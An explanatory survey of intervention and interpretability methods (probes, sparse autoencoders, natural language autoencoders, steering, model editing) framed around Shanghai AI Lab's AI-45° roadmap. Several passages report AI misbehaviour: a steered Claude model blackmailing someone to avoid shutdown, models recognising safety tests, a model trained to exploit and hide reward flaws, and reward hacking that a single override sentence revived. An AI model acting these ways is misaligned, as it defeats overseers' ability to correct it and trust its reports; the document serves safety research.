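# Making AI systems intervenable: the second layer of Shanghai AI Lab's AI-45° roadmap

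## What Shanghai AI Lab's roadmap means by an intervenable AI system

The AI-45° roadmap is a proposal from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed Chinese research institute, for developing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can) without letting safety fall behind. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu et al., 2024) sorts AI safety methods into three layers. The middle one, the Intervenable Layer, concerns people's ability to follow what a model is doing as it reasons, check it, and change it.

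The AI-45° Law takes its name from a graph with AI capability on the horizontal axis and AI safety on the vertical one, and it holds that development should keep to the diagonal. Zhou Bowen, the lab's director and one of the roadmap's four authors, first presented it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2024. According to 郜, 叶 and colleagues (2024), in *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信*, Zhou complained that capability was growing exponentially while safety work was scattered and mostly came after the fact. Zhou accepted short-term fluctuations around the line, but not a long stay below it, or a long stay above it, which would hold back development and industrial use. Since a slope of 45° depends on the units chosen for each axis, and safety has no natural unit, the law is easier to read as a statement of priorities than as something to measure. Zhou has lately preferred a comparison with mountain climbing,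 where each step up needs safe footing, as 范 and 江 (2026) report in *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当*.

The Approximate Alignment Layer, below the Intervenable Layer, contains methods that bring a model's behaviour roughly into line with what people want. Yang and colleagues also put machine unlearning there, which tries to remove a piece of knowledge from a trained model. The Reflectable Layer, above the Intervenable Layer, is for systems that examine the consequences and risks of their own actions. In July 2024, Zhou thought the field was still mostly at approximate alignment, with some early attempts at intervention.

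### Seeing and doing

The order of the layers comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies cause and effect. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) arranges questions on three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. An associational question has the form P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y given that we observe X = x. An interventional question has the form P(Y | do(X = x)), the probability of Y if we set X to x ourselves.

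The two can point in opposite directions. Suppose an ice-cream stall charges a high price on 80% of hot days and 20% of cool ones, and half of all days are hot. On a hot day the stall sells out with probability 0.7 at the high price and 0.9 at the low price. On a cool day the figures are 0.1 and 0.3. In any given weather, then, a high price hurts sales. But somebody who only reads the stall's records will find the reverse, because most high-price days were hot:

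P(sells out | high price) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58

P(sells out | low price) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

To learn what setting the price would do, one has to weigh hot and cool days by how often they occur, whatever the owner used to charge on them. Pearl's formula for this case is P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) P(Z), summed over the values of Z, here the weather:

P(sells out | do(high price)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40

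P(sells out | do(low price)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

The formula works only if the weather is the only common cause of price and sales. Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, call an unobserved common cause a confounder. They also use the notation to define a causal effect, saying that X affects Y if setting X to one value produces a different distribution of Y than setting it to another.

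Counterfactual questions, at the top level, concern what would have happened in a single past case. For example, if I took an aspirin and my headache went away, would it have gone away without the aspirin? Pearl's rule is that no amount of information from a lower level can settle a question on a higher one.

### Where one can intervene in a language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those lists through a stack of layers. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers typically have two parts. An attention step updates each token's numbers using those of earlier tokens, and a small neural network then reworks each token's numbers separately. The last layer produces probabilities for the next token. The model uses these to pick a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation.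 It produces its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, in the same way.

Training fixes a model's weights, which then stay the same from one text to the next. Its activations, the intermediate results of its computation, vary with the input. In a simplified version of the notation in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), the input is a₀, and each layer computes aₖ = fₖ(aₖ₋₁; θ), where θ stands for the weights. Someone can intervene on either the activations or the weights. Overwriting an activation partway through, do(aₖ = a′), changes the run in progress, while altering the weights, do(θ = θ′), changes every run from then on.

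Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate what each kind of evidence can show. A researcher may find that the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse a harmful request, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information. If the researcher overwrites those activations and the refusal rate changes, the finding is interventional, though it holds only under the conditions of the test. A claim that a certain change would have stopped a particular jailbreak (a prompt that got the model to comply when it should have refused) is counterfactual. It needs an explicit causal model of what stays fixed while the change is made, and Joshi and colleagues think most researchers who make such claims lack one.

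### The four demands

Yang and colleagues describe the Intervenable Layer in running prose, without numbering what it requires. Four demands can be drawn from it:

1. Tracing: people can follow each step of the model's reasoning.
2. Verification: people can check whether each step is sound.
3. Real-time control: operators can monitor the reasoning and modify it while the model runs.
4. Prediction: operators can tell in advance what an intervention will do.

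A system could meet some of these criteria and fail the rest. For example, an off switch gives an operator some control over a model that nobody understands. A model can also write an argument that is correct in every line but has little to do with the calculation that produced its answer. The argument would pass verification, but the underlying reasoning would remain untraced.

Prediction is the requirement closest to Pearl's work, since P(Y | do(X = x)) is a forecast of an action's effect. It is also probably the hardest to meet. An operator needs the forecast to hold for untried prompts, but Pearl warns that a machine trained in one environment cannot be expected to do well in another unless the operator knows what has changed between them. The operator cannot learn that from successful laboratory interventions alone.

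Yang and colleagues also list methods for this layer. Learning from human or AI feedback uses judgements of a model's answers to guide further training. Controllable generation constrains the output as the model produces it. Scalable oversight helps people supervise systems whose work they could not check unaided. Adversarial training exposes a model to inputs designed to make it fail. The last method, mechanistic interpretability, is the study of the calculations inside a network.

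The roadmap refers only indirectly to two techniques that one would expect near the top of such a list. It refers to activation steering, which shifts a model's activations during a run, by citing Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method for making answers more truthful. It refers to model editing, which makes a small targeted change to the weights, in a phrase about intervening in "neuron weights".

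### Problems with the definition

The demands and the list do not fit together well. Developers were already training commercial chatbots on human feedback in 2022. That training ends before the user types anything, and it leaves the model about as hard to trace as before. If feedback training is enough for the Intervenable Layer, the field had reached it two years before the roadmap. Yet Yang and colleagues call for new architectures, which makes little sense if the old ones are enough. The layer's lower boundary is also unclear. Unlearning and feedback training both usually adjust the weights through further training, so in Pearl's notation both are do(θ = θ′), and it is hard to see why one should sit a layer above the other.

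A second problem is that the roadmap is ambiguous about who intervenes. Some passages concern people intervening on a model, and others concern a model that can reason about interventions in the world. Pearl's subject was the latter, since he wanted machines that could answer questions like "What if we ban cigarettes?" A system can have either property without the other. People can easily adjust a household thermostat, though it can't reason, and a model could predict the results of drug trials very well even if nobody could correct it. Only people's ability to intervene on the model bears directly on all four demands. Zhou's speech of July 2024 had defined "intervenable" more clearly and narrowly, as covering techniques that intervene on AI systems to probe their causal mechanisms.

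Yang and colleagues offer no metric for any of the demands and no experiment, leaving validation to future work. That is normal for a position paper, but it makes later claims of success difficult to assess. According to Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025), the lab had by then established a core technology system that was "generally aligned, intervenable, and reflective". Nobody can verify that without a threshold for "intervenable". Outsiders can at least test the lab's later releases, which include the reasoning model SafeWork-R1 and the diagnostic toolkit DeepSight.

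### The lab's revision of 2025

In September 2025, Zhou and Lu and three new co-authors replaced the three layers with five levels in *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The first two levels are Alignment and Intervention. The other three are kinds of reflection: a system first imitates safe reasoning, then adapts its own safety mechanisms as it meets new threats, and finally proves mathematically that its safety guarantees hold. The paper was later presented at the machine-learning conference ICML as a position paper under a new title, *Safe AI Should be Resistant and Resilient in an Evolving World* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In their slides for it, they match Intervention to the old Intervenable Layer.

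The definition of intervention has changed. Sun and colleagues treat it as a control problem, in which a system's outputs are monitored and a person or an automated mechanism steps in or halts the system when they cross a threshold. Mechanistic interpretability stays on this level as a way to detect problems inside the model before they reach the output. Learning from human feedback, the oddest entry on the 2024 list, moves down to Alignment. So do knowledge editing (model editing applied to facts) and activation steering, on the grounds that such methods are "static and correlation-based".

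As a reading of Pearl, the demotion of editing and steering is a mistake. Joshi and colleagues classify a method by whether the researcher manipulates the system or only observes it. They therefore class both steering and editing as interventional, citing two well-known editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, as examples. Probes, a standard interpretability tool, are small classifiers that read a property off the model's activations, so they only observe. The revision therefore keeps all of interpretability on the Intervention level, including its purely correlational tools, while removing two ways of acting on a model. This is also inconsistent with Sun and colleagues' own case for interpretability. They value it partly because it lets people "intervene on unsafe internal circuits or representations", but anyone who has located such a circuit must still change either activations or weights to intervene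 on it.

The term "static" fits weight edits, which stay in place until someone undoes them, but not steering, which an operator can turn on or off, or make stronger or weaker, in the middle of an answer.

A better argument for the move concerns reliability. Researchers often find a steering vector (the direction they add to the activations) by comparing activations across examples of two behaviours, and that direction may represent several concepts at once. Joshi and colleagues collect results showing that edits can revert when somebody paraphrases the question, and that steering vectors can be badly calibrated on inputs unlike those used to build them. An operator can certainly change a model with such tools, but it is much less certain that the operator can predict the effect, and prediction is one of the four demands. If Sun and colleagues mean that steering and editing are not yet reliable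 enough to use in a safety system, the evidence supports them.

But the same standard would count against interpretability. Probes also fail on unfamiliar inputs, and circuits that explain a behaviour on one set of prompts may not explain it on another. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that 53.5% used language that could suggest a stronger causal conclusion than the method supported. Language models did most of the classifying, and the figure describes wording, so it does not show that the findings are wrong. Still, it suggests that interpretability is not obviously more reliable than steering and editing, so reliability would not justify keeping it a level above them.

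The 2024 arrangement was loose, but it seems the better guide on this point. Steering and editing are the most direct ways available to change what happens inside a model, though it is doubtful whether operators can predict the result.

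## Finding the internal cause of a behaviour

To correct a model by changing its activations or weights, an operator first has to know which ones to change. A language model computes thousands of numbers per token at every layer, and most of them probably have little to do with any given behaviour. Researchers usually narrow them down in four steps:

1. Choose a behaviour and contrasting inputs, for example a harmful request that the model refuses and a similarly worded harmless one that it answers.
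2. Record the activations on both.
3. Propose a cause, meaning something that differs between the two sets of activations.
4. Intervene on the proposed cause and check whether the behaviour changes.

The first three steps stay on the lowest level of Pearl's ladder, association. Only the fourth tests a cause.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and patching

A probe is the simplest tool for the third step. If h is the list of activations at some layer, a linear probe computes p = σ(w · h + b), where σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. Training picks w and b so that p is near 1 for examples with a given property and near 0 for the rest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, dates the heyday of this work to 2016–2019, when researchers probed language networks for properties such as sentence length and syntactic category.

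Somebody has to name the property before they can train a probe for it. A sparse autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows what to look for. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a mixture of a few entries from a large dictionary, which it learns from the data. An encoder turns h into a list of strengths f, most of them zero, and a decoder adds up the corresponding dictionary entries to give a reconstruction ĥ. In its basic form, training minimises

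L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the penalty, the network could spread every activation over the whole dictionary, and the result would be no easier to read than the original numbers. Each dictionary entry is a feature, which researchers name afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers had applied the method to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

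Activation patching belongs to the fourth step. Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model keeps the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the corrupted prompt replaces the tower with the Colosseum. The score is the model's raw preference for "Paris" over "Rome", and it is 4 on the clean run and −2 on the corrupted one. The researcher then runs the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the score rises to 2.5, the patch has restored

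(2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 75%

of the effect. The percentages for different activations need not add up to 100, since later layers often carry copies of what earlier ones computed. The result also holds only for this pair of prompts until someone tries others.

### Why a readable property may not be used

A probe will detect something a model has computed even if the model computed it for another purpose and it plays no part in the answer at hand. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), informal research notes from the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example. When asked for the colour of grass, a model activated two features that both seemed to represent "green", judging by the texts that activated them and the words they made more likely. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

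The features differed in what they connected to later in the network. The idle one fed into features for hex codes, the six-character strings that specify colours in web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing that feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

They then tested whether such connections help in general. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group changed the model's answer when suppressed. They had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features in each group. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ordering would average 0.5.

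| Information given about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it favours | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

I think the first row is the more striking result for anyone who has relied on feature labels, because the standard description was barely better than guessing. Downstream connections helped, though 0.355 is still far from 0, and ten groups is a small sample. The experiment is directly relevant to the roadmap's demand for prediction because it concerns what an intervention will do before anyone makes it.

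Anthropic also applied the method to several features related to desperation. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others led to features for talking about it. Strengthening that feature, but none of the others, made Claude Haiku 4.5 blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown, in a fictional scenario where it normally refuses.

### DeepSight, the lab's own diagnostic tool

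In February 2026, Shanghai AI Lab released *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit with two parts. DeepSafe runs models through more than 20 safety benchmarks, and DeepScan measures the internal structure of open models. The researchers hope that combining the two will reveal the "internal root causes" of unsafe behaviour, which benchmarks alone cannot.

X-Boundary, one of DeepScan's four diagnostics, averages a model's activations separately for safe, harmful and borderline prompts, then measures the distances between the averages. Mistral-Small-24B had a safe–harmful separation score of only 1.89. Zhang and colleagues connect this to the model's weak defences, citing its result of 26.74% on the Flames benchmark. They don't make clear whether that figure is the share of attacks that succeeded or the share of safe answers, so the model may have failed about a quarter of the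 time or about three quarters.

Too much separation also seemed to hurt. Gemma-3-27B scored 2998.57, but only 71.93% on the safety benchmark SALAD-Bench and 39.87% on MedHallu, which tests whether models can spot false medical statements. Zhang and colleagues infer that pushing safe and harmful prompts so far apart leaves the model poor at judging cases in between. However, the distance between averages also depends on how large a model's activations are, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma-3-27B occasionally produces activations far larger than the rest. Unless the score corrects for this, activation size could explain some of the gap between 1.89 and 2998.57.

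TELLME, the second diagnostic, gives a model a higher score when its activations for one behaviour are close together and those for different behaviours are far apart. Qwen2.5-72B scored 951.76 and did well on HarmBench, a test of resistance to attacks, with 86.97%. InternLM3-8B scored 285.37, and Zhang and colleagues think its overlapping representations make it less stable under attack. But Qwen2.5-72B has nine times as many parameters and comes from a different developer. Size could improve both the TELLME score and resistance to attacks, which would make it a confounder like the weather in the ice-cream example.

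SPIN estimates how much the neurons that matter for fairness overlap with those that matter for privacy, with lower scores meaning less overlap. GLM-4.5-Air had the best score, −16.51, while Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B both scored about −14.95. But GLM scored only 66.44% on overall text safety, lower than both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GLM's well-organised internal structure has not yet carried over into its behaviour. It is at least as likely that this overlap has little to do with whether a model resists harmful requests.

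The fourth diagnostic, MI-Peaks, measures how much information a model's activations contain about the correct answer at each step of its reasoning, and detects sudden jumps. Zhang and colleagues switched it off for their experiments, although it is the only one of the four that follows the reasoning as it unfolds and so comes closest to the tracing the roadmap requires.

The results above are correlations across eleven models. DeepScan records activations without changing anything inside a model, so it doesn't show that separation or overlap causes anything. Zhang and colleagues go further, saying that adjusting prompts cannot fix a model like Mistral-Small-24B and that developers need to retrain it to pull safe and harmful representations apart. Testing that prediction would require retraining the model and rerunning DeepSafe. DeepScan gives users direct access to the activations, so adding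 a patching test should not be hard.

### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published a rather different tool in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary English. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and has to work out the original activation. Training minimises the average of

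‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers start both off on text summaries written by another Claude model. After that, reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor get close to h, while the reconstructor learns from its errors. The finished NLAs captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations, up from 30–40% after the summaries.

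This procedure does not reward descriptions for being true, and the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse.

They also tested the descriptions by intervention. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" or "house" became the usual endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the other completions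 were odd. Replacing the activation outright, as in patching, did not change the rhyme in this model.

The most practical success involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, as if the model had concluded that the user was a Russian speaker. This led the team to search the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The evidence came from these examples, as the descriptions had only provided a lead.

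How far to believe the descriptions is disputed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contained false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which did not fall with further training. For example, an NLA given a passage on Korean history would name a historical source that the passage never mentions. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens. Anyone can check claims about the text against the text itself, but there is no comparable reference for checking claims about what the model is "thinking".

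*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes a related objection, that a description can identify an activation without describing it well, as a number plate does for a car. It cites a similar, independently developed system whose descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trace part of the problem to the training signal. A reconstructor that makes a single best guess cannot distinguish descriptions that imply the same average activation but different ranges of possible activations. Their version models the whole range, and it slowed the growth of false claims without making the descriptions less useful.

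Some evidence also suggests that the verbaliser reads the model's activations rather than just guessing at the surrounding text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on twelve models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. NLAs built for the original models named the word at 14–27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead fed in the difference between the altered and original models' activations, and recovered the word for most of the models they tried. The verbaliser can't have copied the word from the text, because it isn't there, although guessing from the hints might explain part of the result.

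### When reading the transcript is enough

Internal methods take more resources than reading what a model writes, so they need to reveal something that reading would miss. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, they can do so only where the activations contain information that the transcript does not. A good candidate is evidence that the model has detected a likely test without mentioning it, because a model that detects a safety test may behave better than it would with real users.

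Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6 for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. NLA descriptions indicated this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced it. The rate was 4% on ordinary coding sessions. The rate fell when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts these checks as evidence that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. The checks do not settle whether that state amounts to the belief described.

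In the blackmail evaluation, the transcript revealed the model's suspicion better than the NLA did. The model stated its suspicion openly in a short passage, which the NLA mostly missed because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand. They sampled because NLAs are slow, generating about 500 tokens of description for each activation, which makes it impractical to cover a whole transcript longer than roughly ten thousand tokens. Researchers are developing readers that need less compute. In the October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey present one that needs only a single linear calculation per layer and picks up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than its predecessors.

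The fullest comparison with other methods comes from an auditing exercise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about supposed flaws in its reward system from fabricated research documents. It had also learned to exploit these flaws, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor then had to find the root cause of this behaviour using different sets of tools.

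With an NLA, the auditor could succeed without any access to the training data, and the NLA also improved its results when it could search all of the data. Sparse autoencoders didn't help in either case. But when the auditor could search only the first-stage training data, which contained the fabricated documents, it found them almost at once and the NLA added nothing. NLAs mainly helped the auditor connect the model's odd habits to their causes, and didn't reveal many more habits. Outside auditors rarely have a developer's training data, so the NLA's success without it is probably the most important result for regulators, provided the developer lets them see the activations.

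### How much understanding is enough

Results like these have led some leading researchers to change their goals. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on safety problems and measure its progress on concrete tasks. They wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve long chains of thought and models acting as agents (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

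In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gives two reasons for his team's change of direction. The first comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in safety tests because it recognised them as tests. Researchers suppressed this recognition by subtracting the difference in activations between a prompt about a test and one about a real user. Years of work towards a complete account of neural networks contributed nothing to this method. The second is the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but worse than probes and steering vectors at detecting or changing a concept that researchers could already name.

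Anthropic's team has since made a similar move. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating activations into text was going well enough that Anthropic had begun running monitors based on it in production. Lindsey doesn't consider these monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The work is still urgent, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read transcripts have less to find.

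Complete understanding still has many supporters. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) put 30–60 full-time researchers on the pragmatic side, while its page on *Reverse engineering* estimated 100–200 for the older programme and described it as aimed at the worst case. The argument for complete understanding is strongest in that case. If a model were hiding its goals, a tool that detected this would be very valuable, but a tool that found nothing would prove little unless researchers knew that it had covered everything. Barez and colleagues warn that partial understanding can create false confidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that, under their own method, a model may be unable to put into words the trigger for a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off), even where mechanistic tools can detect it.

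Nanda thinks that guaranteeing a model contains no deception is too narrow a goal for the field, and so far nobody has come close to such a guarantee for a frontier model. I think the choice is less stark than the two camps make it look.

The experiment on downstream connections used only a small part of a model's internal connections, but this was enough to better predict which feature would change an answer.

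## Changing activations and weights

An operator who has found a likely cause can act on it by steering the model's activations or editing its weights. Because steering is temporary, it suits tendencies the operator wants to adjust or switch off again, such as how readily the model refuses. Editing the weights makes a lasting change and suits narrow corrections, such as replacing an outdated fact. Both methods often work on the cases an operator tries first but fail on others, which is probably the best reason for demoting them, as the lab did in its 2025 revision.

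### Steering a model during a run

Representation engineering is the general name for controlling a model through patterns in its activations. Its standard tool, the steering vector, needs only examples of two contrasting behaviours. The operator picks a layer, averages the activations there over each set of examples, and subtracts:

v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

During a later run, the operator replaces the activation h at that layer with

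h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the average is (4, 1) when the model refuses and (1, 1) when it complies. Then v = (3, 0), and with α = 0.5 an activation of (2, 5) becomes (3.5, 5).

The layer matters because an early one may not yet represent the behaviour, while a change at a late one has little remaining computation to affect. Researchers usually choose the layer that best separates the two behaviours on fresh examples. They then raise α in steps, measuring the target behaviour and some unrelated ability. Repetitive or incoherent text, unfinished answers and falling scores on unrelated tasks are signs that α is too high.

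Even at a sensible strength, a vector that works on average can have no effect on some prompts and the opposite of the intended effect on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied why this happens in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The vector v is the average of the activation differences between pairs of contrasting examples, and steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions. For instance, (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each of them, where 1 means the same direction. But (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), which has a similarity of only 0.32 with each.

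Steering also worked better when the two behaviours lay further apart along v. Braun concludes that some behaviours don't correspond to any single straight direction. Better training prompts may not help with those, because seven wordings produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well and tended to succeed on the same behaviours. These are correlations in one fairly old model. Still, an operator can calculate both measures before steering, which is useful because the roadmap requires prediction.

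### A test against reward hacking

Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing the task as intended. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with corrupted tests that only a cheating solution could pass. They built one vector from the difference between passages in which the model planned to cheat and passages in which it declined to. They optimised another to make honest statements more likely and cheating ones less likely.

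Besides adding vectors at every token, they tried capping, which changes an activation only if it goes too far in the cheating direction. With v scaled to length 1 and a limit τ, the rule is

h′ = h − max(0, v·h − τ) v

Each setting had 60 runs, covering 30 tasks twice. The uncorrupted versions of the same tasks measured the cost to the model's programming ability. These are some of the settings they tried:

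| Intervention | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Written rules against cheating | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Mean-difference vector, added | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Mean-difference vector, capped | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Optimised vector, added | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Optimised vector, added more strongly | 0% | 95% | 72% |

The fall in cheating is large enough to be convincing, but the differences in the last column are too small to be. With 60 runs, the 90% interval around the baseline's 75% is 65% to 83%.

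Written rules did about as well as steering and are much easier to use. Meek and colleagues reply that rules are fragile, because most of their benefit disappeared when one sentence in the user's message told the model to disregard any rule that stopped it from passing the tests. This is a fair criticism, but the team did not report how steered models responded to the same sentence.

The vectors also had some effect outside programming. On 309 other questions, the mean-difference vector reduced cheating from 42% to 28% without producing more broken answers. An optimised vector, rebuilt for these questions, cut cheating to 6%, but broken answers rose from 4% to 11%. An operator could not have predicted the right strength from the programming results alone. The researchers had to retune it for the new questions, using 24 units of the mean-difference vector instead of the 4 that had been enough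 for programming.

The mean-difference vector also probably does not represent cheating alone. Steering towards it while the model wrote stories made the characters lie more often. Steering away from it partly pushed the model towards finishing its task, probably because the model tended to decline to cheat just before submitting its work.

### What a successful vector does inside the model

A steered model may give the right answer without computing it in the usual way. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether steering recreates the activations a model naturally has when doing a task. They gave Qwen ten examples of turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama ten examples of English–Spanish translation. In a second version of each prompt, they shuffled the answers, so that "dog" might go with "gato".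 They then tried to restore the right behaviour on the shuffled prompts.

The reference was activation patching at the chosen layer and every later one, using activations from the correct prompt. The table compares how much other changes raised the model's preference for the right answer, over 64 new prompts per model.

| Change to the shuffled run | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the chosen layer and all later ones | 100% | 100% |
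| Patch the chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the steering vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the steering vector at full strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |

"Natural size" is the distance between the model's own activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. The full-strength vectors were 77 times the median natural size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. A change that large probably doesn't put the model into its usual state for the task.

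The vector's direction mattered a lot in Llama, where other vectors of the same length had little effect or made things worse. In Qwen, a vector built for a different task worked at least as well as the intended one. An operator who tested only the intended vector would have misunderstood why it worked.

Shih and colleagues studied one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, and intervened only at the last token of the prompt. The natural state may be spread over several tokens or layers, and patching only one of them would then fail even if the model used that state. The result shows that steering can succeed without recreating a natural activation, but not how often this happens.

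### A register that the model goes on to use

The same researchers also produced a much more predictable intervention. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves through eight possible states and write down the state after each move. In one version, the states behave like the positions of a square as it is rotated and flipped, so the order of the moves matters. One bit of the state depends on that order.

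At the token where the model had just written this bit, the researchers changed the activations to represent the opposite value but left the written token alone. If the model used the internal value as a register (where a computer stores a number it is working with), it should apply the next move to the altered state. It did so 91% of the time in the version with the square and 80% in another, compared with about 2% for random changes of the same kind. A Mistral model reached 94% and 93%.

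The edit did more than push the model towards a particular answer. When the researchers kept the altered state but changed the next move, the next state usually changed to match. They also copied in the activation from another run in which a different state came next. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases and the other run's continuation in 20%. In the version with the square, the model stayed on the altered path for at least three more steps when it wrote its own trace.

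This comes closer to the roadmap's demand for prediction than ordinary steering does, because anyone who knows the puzzle's rules can work out the result in advance. But the researchers had trained the model to write out its state, and the rules were completely known, whereas nobody has comparable rules for a model that is giving legal advice. The experiment also raises a problem for people who supervise models by reading their reasoning, because the written state differed from the state the model computed from, and the transcript gave no sign of the change until the next step came out wrong.

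### Writing one fact into the weights

Model editing began to attract wide interest after Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, in 2022. ROME treats a weight matrix W in one of the middle layers as a lookup table. When the model reads "the Eiffel Tower", earlier calculations produce a list of numbers k, called a key. Multiplying it by W gives a value, Wk, that carries facts about the tower. To move the tower to Rome, the editor finds its key k*, searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Rome", and changes W so that k* now produces v*:

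W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The matrix C records which directions keys commonly take in ordinary text, and C⁻¹ weakens the edit along those directions. The update is "rank-one" because it is a single column multiplied by a single row, so it can shift outputs along only one line.

A two-dimensional example shows where side effects come from. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves every input as it is, and let k* = (1, 1) and v* = (3, 1). The old output for k* is (1, 1), so the edit has to add (2, 0):

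W′ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] + (2, 0)(1, 1)ᵀ / 2 = [[2, 1], [0, 1]]

The new matrix sends (1, 1) to (3, 1), as intended, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged because that input is at right angles to k*. But it also changes the output for (1, 0) from (1, 0) to (2, 0). With C equal to the identity, the edit changes each input's output in proportion to the input's overlap with k*, so the output for (1, 0) changes by half as much as the output for k*. If the key for another Paris landmark overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's, the edit will change the output for that landmark too.

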